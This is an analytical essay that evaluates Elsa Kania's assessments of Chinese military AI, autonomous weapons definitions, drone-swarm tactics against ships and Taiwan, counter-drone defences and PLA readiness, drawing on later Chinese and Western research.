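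The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is a complication. China bought it in 1994, and Chinese industry later copied it as the ASN-301. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences, and it circles there while a receiver searches for radar signals. It compares any signals with a stored list of radar types. If one matches, the Harpy follows it to the antenna and explodes.

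The crew chose the area and the kinds of radar to attack, but nobody chose that particular radar. The Harpy is therefore an autonomous weapon under the American definition. It needs no machine learning, since an engineer can write ordinary code to compare frequencies and pulse patterns. Its autonomy is also very narrow. It can't recognise a tank, and it loses its signal if the radar crew switches the radar off.

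It is much less clear whether the Harpy is an AI weapon in the PLA's sense. The dictionary mentions "knowledge base systems", and a stored list of radars might count as one. If it does, China had bought an AI weapon 26 years before Kania found no direct evidence of one in the field. Even if the Harpy isn't "intelligent" by this definition, it picks its own targets, so her finding doesn't mean that the PLA lacked weapons that do this. She did write that autonomy does not require AI, but she made this easy to forget by using the Chinese definition as her test.

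### China's position at the United Nations

In April 2018 Chinese diplomats told a UN group of experts that China wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Kania examined each of the five characteristics they listed for such a weapon: it is lethal, it works without human intervention or control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately whatever the conditions or targets, and it learns from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations.

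If a weapon had to have all five to be banned, the ban would cover almost nothing. Kania observed that no military seemed to want a weapon it could not stop, and that an indiscriminate weapon would already break the laws of war. The definitions give very different results when applied to the weapons discussed above.

| Weapon | AI weapon (PLA dictionary) | Autonomous weapon (US directive) | Banned under China's 2018 definition |
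|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Unclear; depends on whether a stored list counts as AI | Yes | No; it attacks only radars and does not learn |
| Missile that recognises ships but waits for approval | Probably | No | No; a person intervenes |
| University swarm of January 2026 | Probably, if it can strike as described | Unknown; depends on who approves a strike | Probably not; a soldier controls it and its reported training took place offline |

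Kania concluded that China was presenting itself as a supporter of a ban while continuing to develop a broad range of autonomous weapons. She linked this to "legal warfare", using law to constrain an opponent while avoiding constraints oneself. The text of the definition supports her view of its effect, but China's intent is harder to establish. She recognised that other major powers were no more eager to accept limits on their own weapons.

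Chinese diplomats called for a binding treaty again in October 2019. A month later Mark Esper, then US Secretary of Defense, said that Chinese companies were selling drones to the Middle East "advertised as capable of full autonomy". Kania thought Esper probably meant a drone made by the company Ziyan. An advertisement is poor evidence of what a drone can do, but it shows that the seller expected customers to want autonomy.

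### Untested systems

Kania also worried that the PLA, in its hurry to gain an advantage, could deploy systems that were "unsafe, untested, or unreliable under actual operational conditions". Autonomy adds complexity, and complex systems tend to fail more often, especially when an enemy interferes with them. If a weapon keeps learning during a war, the enemy can also try to feed it misleading data.

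Her evidence that the PLA might rush unsafe autonomous weapons into use was mostly indirect. The PLA had not published its testing practices, and it had no recent combat experience to check its expectations against. This supports concern about a rush, but she had no example of the PLA deploying an unsafe autonomous weapon. She also acknowledged that it had several test bases and seemed fairly pragmatic about safety. Chinese specialists had begun to discuss the risks, and in September 2019 the PLA's Academy of Military Science held a conference on the legal problems of military AI.

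Later Chinese writing further supports her worry. In 2024 Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles. In those articles, Chinese defence experts described trouble collecting good military data, testing AI systems and protecting the networks those systems depend on. The articles are now several years old, but Liang reported that in September 2026 CETC was still asking for more realistic drills.

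## What could drones and swarms do in a war, and is the PLA ready to use them?

In her 2018 CASI report, Kania listed eight missions for the PLA's drones, few of which involve firing a weapon. Three provide information: reconnaissance, helping missiles and artillery aim and then checking the damage, and relaying data between distant units. Two aim to blind the enemy, through information operations (for drones, mainly jamming) and the suppression of air defences. In another, a single drone finds a target and strikes it. The remaining two, target practice and logistics, are support work.

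Kania's survey of the services showed that most of the drones then in use were small reconnaissance types. Her testimony a year earlier gave the army's ASN-207 as a typical example. It scouts, relays radio traffic and jams, and its maker in Xi'an had delivered thousands of drones to the PLA. Some ground troops had a hand-launched model. The Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, seemed to use drones mostly to spot targets and assess damage. The air force's GJ-1, which carries precision weapons, was an exception. In 2018, the PLA had few drones suitable for attacking an aircraft carrier.

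### Overwhelming a defence

Kania thought swarms might change this, because many cheap drones arriving together could exhaust the defences of a very expensive target. Her examples of targets for such a saturation attack were American carriers and Taiwan's air defences. In the Jamestown Foundation article, she wrote that swarming lowers the cost of attack relative to the difficulty of defence, but she qualified the carrier example with "perhaps".

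This example is not Kania's, and its numbers are made up. Suppose a defence has 30 shots, each with an 80 per cent chance of destroying a drone, and fires only once at each drone. It will stop about 24. If 48 drones attack (one Atlas launcher's load), about 24 get through. If 96 attack, about 72 get through, so doubling the attack triples the number that reach the target. Against only 15 drones, the same defence could fire twice at each, and on average fewer than one would survive (15 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6).

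Using the same numbers, the defender needs an average of 1.25 more shots to stop one more drone, so it spends less than the attacker only if a shot costs under 80 per cent of the price of a drone. Air-defence missiles usually cost far more than small drones.

Kania also suggested that the PLA might send its old, converted J-6 fighter jets along with a swarm. If the defenders fire 20 of their 30 shots at J-6s, the other ten stop about eight small drones, and about 40 of the 48 get through. Azerbaijan tried something similar against Armenia in 2020. According to a Chinese military newspaper cited by Ditter, the Azerbaijanis flew converted An-2 transport aircraft into range, and Armenian crews gave away their positions by switching on their radars or firing. That supports Kania's suggestion, although Taiwan's crews have had years to study the tactic.

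The illustration leaves out most of the difficulties of such an attack, starting with range and finding the ship. A drone flying at 150 km/h would need two hours to cover the 300 km to a carrier's last known position, and in that time a carrier moving at 30 knots could travel about 110 km in any direction. The drones would have to search a circle of roughly 38,000 square kilometres, slightly larger than Taiwan, unless somebody kept sending them new positions over a link that the enemy will try to jam. Radar sites and runways on Taiwan don't move, so Kania's Taiwan example is easier to believe than her carrier example. Mobile missile launchers on the island are harder targets because their crews can hide them.

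The drones must also arrive close together, so the first to leave an Atlas launcher would have to circle and wait for the rest. But a tight group is vulnerable to weapons that disable many drones at once. A small drone that hits a carrier is more likely to wreck a radar or parked aircraft than to sink the ship.

Chinese writers often cite American simulations in support of the idea. The *People's Daily* wrote in 2019 that these had shown the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system to be "unable to deal with drone swarm attacks". A Chinese engineering journal later cited early research at the Naval Postgraduate School in which an average of 2.8 drones got through when eight attacked an Aegis destroyer. That result is less severe than the newspaper's description, since the ship stopped about five of the eight, but nearly three hits could still be serious.

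The figure also doesn't fit the illustration above, in which a defence with 30 shots would almost always stop eight drones. A destroyer carries many more than eight missiles, so its crew probably ran out of time rather than ammunition. Small drones are hard to detect until they are close, which may matter as much as their number.

### Plans for Taiwan

Kania gave few details of how the PLA would use swarms in a campaign, but Chinese researchers have since written much more about it, and Ditter's study collects their work. In 2020, writers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology proposed uses for swarms throughout an island landing. During the crossing, swarms would watch the enemy and deliver medicine and equipment. At the beach they would lure radars away from the main force, jam them and strike hidden strongpoints. Afterwards they would clear obstacles ahead of the troops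 and fly beside crewed aircraft.

The list is long, but its writers say the technology was still "in the theoretical research stage" in China. They wrote this four years after the airshow announcements that Kania had called breakthroughs.

In June 2024 a team led by Chen Huijie, a PLA engineer, published simulations of a drone-only blockade of an island shaped roughly like Taiwan. The simulated force included large reconnaissance drones, armed drones, smaller aircraft for close inspection, and cruise missiles that home in on radio emissions. The team reported that more drones, or better ones, "did not necessarily yield better results" once the force was large and varied enough. The argument that more drones are better at overwhelming a ship therefore does not necessarily apply to watching an area.

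The team also concluded that such a force could suppress the island's defenders and keep outside help away. A simulation is limited evidence for such broad conclusions, especially when its highest-flying drones were out of reach of most air-defence missiles.

### Stopping a swarm, and why the PLA needs to

Chinese researchers have also worked on defence against drones. The journal articles Ditter reviewed divide it into four functions: detecting the drones, disrupting them without physical destruction ("soft kill"), destroying them ("hard kill"), and hiding or faking targets. A May 2024 article arranged these functions by distance from the target.

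| Distance | Detection | Disruption or deception | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 200 km | Satellites, radar, high-altitude drones | None listed | Long-range artillery against launchers and drone bases |
| 200 to 50 km | Early-warning radar and aircraft, ground scouts | Jamming or deceiving the drones' links to the ground and to each other | Air-defence missiles |
| 50 to 5 km | Radar, radio, infrared and sound sensors, drones | Directional jamming | Microwaves, lasers, anti-aircraft guns, armed drones |
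| Under 5 km | None listed | Jamming, smoke, dummy targets | Lasers, microwaves, massed artillery, rapid-fire guns |

This system would have plenty of time to respond to a slow swarm if it were detected early, because drones flying at 150 km/h take 80 minutes to cover 200 km. But a ship's own radar can't detect drones below the horizon. If the antenna is 20 metres above the sea and the drones fly at 10 metres, the radar can't detect them until they are about 31 km away, which leaves less than 13 minutes. The outer two rows therefore depend on aircraft and satellites that an enemy would also attack.

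High-power microwaves are the most direct defense against saturation. A laser burns one drone at a time, while a microwave burst can damage the electronics of every drone within a wide beam. Researchers at the North University of China wrote in 2023 that the United States, Russia and Israel considered microwaves better suited than lasers to fighting swarms. If one burst disabled ten drones, five bursts would be enough to disable the 48 in the illustration. The attackers could spread their drones out to avoid this, but they would lose some of the benefit of arriving together.

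The PLA has a pressing reason to study all this, because its own ships could be targets. Kania wrote mainly about swarms as a threat to American ships, but to invade Taiwan, China would have to send a large fleet across a narrow strait, and Taiwan's forces would know roughly where to look for it. In 2024, Chinese researchers wrote in the journal *Laser and Infrared* that small drone swarms and uncrewed boats increasingly threatened China's fleets, which were "in urgent need" of a fast, cost-effective defence.

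The navy was practising defence against drone swarms by January 2026. OODA Loop's *PLA drills target swarms of suicide drones* describes state television footage of a drill in which a mock enemy sent attack drones in very low over the sea and the defenders used ship-borne missiles and other interceptors. The navy chose both the attack and the footage, so the drill is better evidence of what worries it than of how well it would defend itself. The saturation argument also relies on defenders using expensive weapons such as these missiles.

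### How long the GJ-1 took

Kania was more cautious about whether the PLA was ready to use its drones than about what they might do. The GJ-1, an aircraft much simpler to use than a swarm, is the best evidence for her caution. Its chief designer, whom she cited in her testimony, said development began in 2005 and the aircraft first flew in 2007. The air force began selecting pilots in 2010 and formed the first unit in 2011.

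The unit then needed several more years of training. According to her essay for The Strategy Bridge, the air force's drones flew in the 2012 Red Sword exercise, but only for reconnaissance and imagery. Li Hao carried out the live-fire strike with the GJ-1 in 2014, and the aircraft joined a multinational counterterrorism exercise that year. It took part in another exercise in 2016. In 2017, ten years after its first flight and six after the first unit was formed, it practised strikes by day and night.

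These dates come from Chinese publicity, so the unit may have reached some of the milestones earlier. It also reached them in exercises, and flying a slow aircraft over a friendly range is much easier than flying it near an enemy's missiles. Still, the milestones show how much work remained after the engineers had finished. The pilots had to learn a new job, and Li Hao helped write the training requirements because there were no standard materials.

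A swarm might take longer than the GJ-1 to enter service, because the PLA could study the American Predator for years before it flew the GJ-1, while no military had a swarm in routine service to copy. But small drones are cheap enough to crash, so a unit can experiment with them more freely. We can't predict how long a swarm will take from the GJ-1 alone, though it is a good reason not to treat a first flight as a date of entry into service.

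### Operators and equipment

Kania found that the PLA opened its first drone course for cadets at the Army Artillery Academy in 1994 and drafted its first training outline for drones in 2001. By 2017 nearly a dozen military academies taught the subject, though she could not determine how good the teaching was. Ju Xiaocheng, the "golden launcher", had reportedly taught about 80 per cent of the PLA's drone specialists. That is to Ju's credit, but it also suggests a worryingly small teaching staff.

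Training was another difficulty. Kania thought competition with crewed aircraft for airspace might restrict how often drone units could fly. She also cited a 2016 article in the PLA's newspaper, with a headline to the effect that a drone unit had no opponent to test itself against and could try the missile battalion next door. But because the PLA was training in peacetime, she thought it had perhaps avoided so far some of the recruitment and retention problems that constant operations had caused the Americans.

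Kania expected the PLA to struggle with training as its drones became more complex, and called it a "myth" that automated systems need less expertise. Chinese specialists writing since 2020 have often disagreed, listing easy operator training among the advantages of drones. One wrote in 2023 that the drones in Ukraine needed little or no training.

The two sides are partly talking about different skills. A soldier can learn to fly a small quadcopter quite quickly, but a brigade must also keep its drones working under jamming, avoid hitting its own aircraft and get the pictures to someone who can use them. The same 2023 writer came fairly close to Kania's view, listing integration with existing combat systems as a weakness of drones in Ukraine and telling the PLA to hold regular drills.

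In her testimony, Kania also named engines, data links and sensors as continuing problems for Chinese industry. A poor engine limits how high and far a drone can fly and how much it can carry. Poor sensors limit what its crew can recognise from a safe distance, and a weak data link is easier to jam. Links and sensors matter most for a swarm, because the drones must share information and find targets for themselves.

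### Are any swarms in service?

The closest thing to a swarm in a combat unit appeared in July 2021. Ditter describes a state television report on an exercise in which an amphibious brigade of the 73rd Group Army attacked an island, led by what the broadcaster called a drone swarm. Small rotary-wing drones scouted the defences before the troops attacked. A Chinese defence magazine later added that some of the drones had carried out jamming and others had made suicide attacks.

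This is better evidence of military use than any of CETC's record flights, because soldiers were practising an actual task. But television reporters use the word "swarm" loosely. Several pilots, each flying one quadcopter, could have done most of what the film showed, and a single exercise doesn't mean the brigade had such drones permanently.

In 2025 CASI researchers found no public evidence that the PLA's swarm prototypes were fully operational in ordinary combat units. Another CASI study that year examined the problems of integrating drones into the force. The tests shown on television in 2026 don't overturn the finding about swarms, since a military university ran one and the other showed Atlas on its makers' own range. The PLA could have a secret swarm unit, but it has publicised much less impressive things.

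Purchasing records provide evidence that depends less on television. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals, which are notices inviting suppliers to bid, that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The study's page at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) lists requests for software to combine data from many sensors and software to support commanders' decisions, including decisions about targets. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the requests also covered drone swarms.

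The requests show what the PLA wanted to buy, but not whether suppliers delivered it or brigades learned to use it. The most sensitive purchases are also unlikely to appear in public notices. Even so, the requests are a step beyond the early research guidelines Kania found in 2016. They are consistent with CASI's finding about line units and with a military that is buying and experimenting widely.

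Reports from autumn 2026 in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, suggest that training remains uneven. *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (October 2026) described Beijing's effort to learn from Ukraine as the most systematic of any outside power, but limited because China isn't fighting in the war. *How are Chinese infantry units training to survive drone-filled battlefields?* (November 2026) reported that brigades were trying out counter-drone measures and that analysts feared duplicated effort. Kania had noticed something similar a decade earlier in drone units that each wrote their own training material, a kind of local initiative that is useful only if someone collects the results.

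Readiness also depends on how much officers may decide for themselves, and there have been complaints in the PLA's newspaper about a slow chain of command. If a ship's radar picks up a low-flying swarm 13 minutes away, a captain who needs five minutes to get permission to fire loses more than a third of the available time. Better decision software won't help much if the captain still has to wait for permission.

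### Could China overtake by a different route?

Kania's most ambitious claim was that swarms might form part of a Chinese "counter-offset", a term she followed with a question mark in her heading. It refers to the Third Offset, an American programme of the mid-2010s to counter rivals' growing strength with autonomy, artificial intelligence and other new technologies. She argued that the PLA was watching this programme closely but might not simply copy it. The PLA hoped to "overtake around a corner", a Chinese expression for passing a rival on a bend instead of chasing it down the straight. That could mean using cheap drones against the expensive ships and aircraft on which American power depends.

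There is good evidence that the PLA had such an ambition. *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, found that in 2021 the PLA identified swarms as an area in which it could aim to surpass the United States, even though it was behind in drone technology overall. China also has the factories to make small drones in large numbers. Ditter cites an industry association's estimate that Chinese companies control 90 per cent of the international consumer drone market. Even if this is somewhat high, a country that makes so many small drones has an obvious reason to prefer a way of fighting that uses them up.

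Ditter's study also cites a financial report on a Chinese drone maker, in which analysts estimated China's military drone market at about 6 billion yuan for 2023 and expected it to pass 10 billion within a few years. The analysts assumed that China spends the same share of its defence budget on drones as the United States does, so their estimate isn't evidence that China has caught up.

The evidence that China is taking a different route is weaker. Much of the Chinese case for swarms rests on American work, including the simulation of the Aegis destroyer. Wu Minwen, a PLA professor who has written widely on swarms, uses a US Navy micro-drone to explain why numbers matter and an American laboratory's algorithms to explain how software helps. According to The Decoder, the CSET researchers think the United States still leads in computing power and operational experience, though slow purchasing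 is weakening its position.

Cheap drones also help China's opponents, because they favour whoever is attacking large, costly targets, and both sides would have many of those at sea in a war over Taiwan. Kania's argument is strongest if American carriers come within reach of the Chinese coast, and weakest when the targets are Chinese troopships in the strait.
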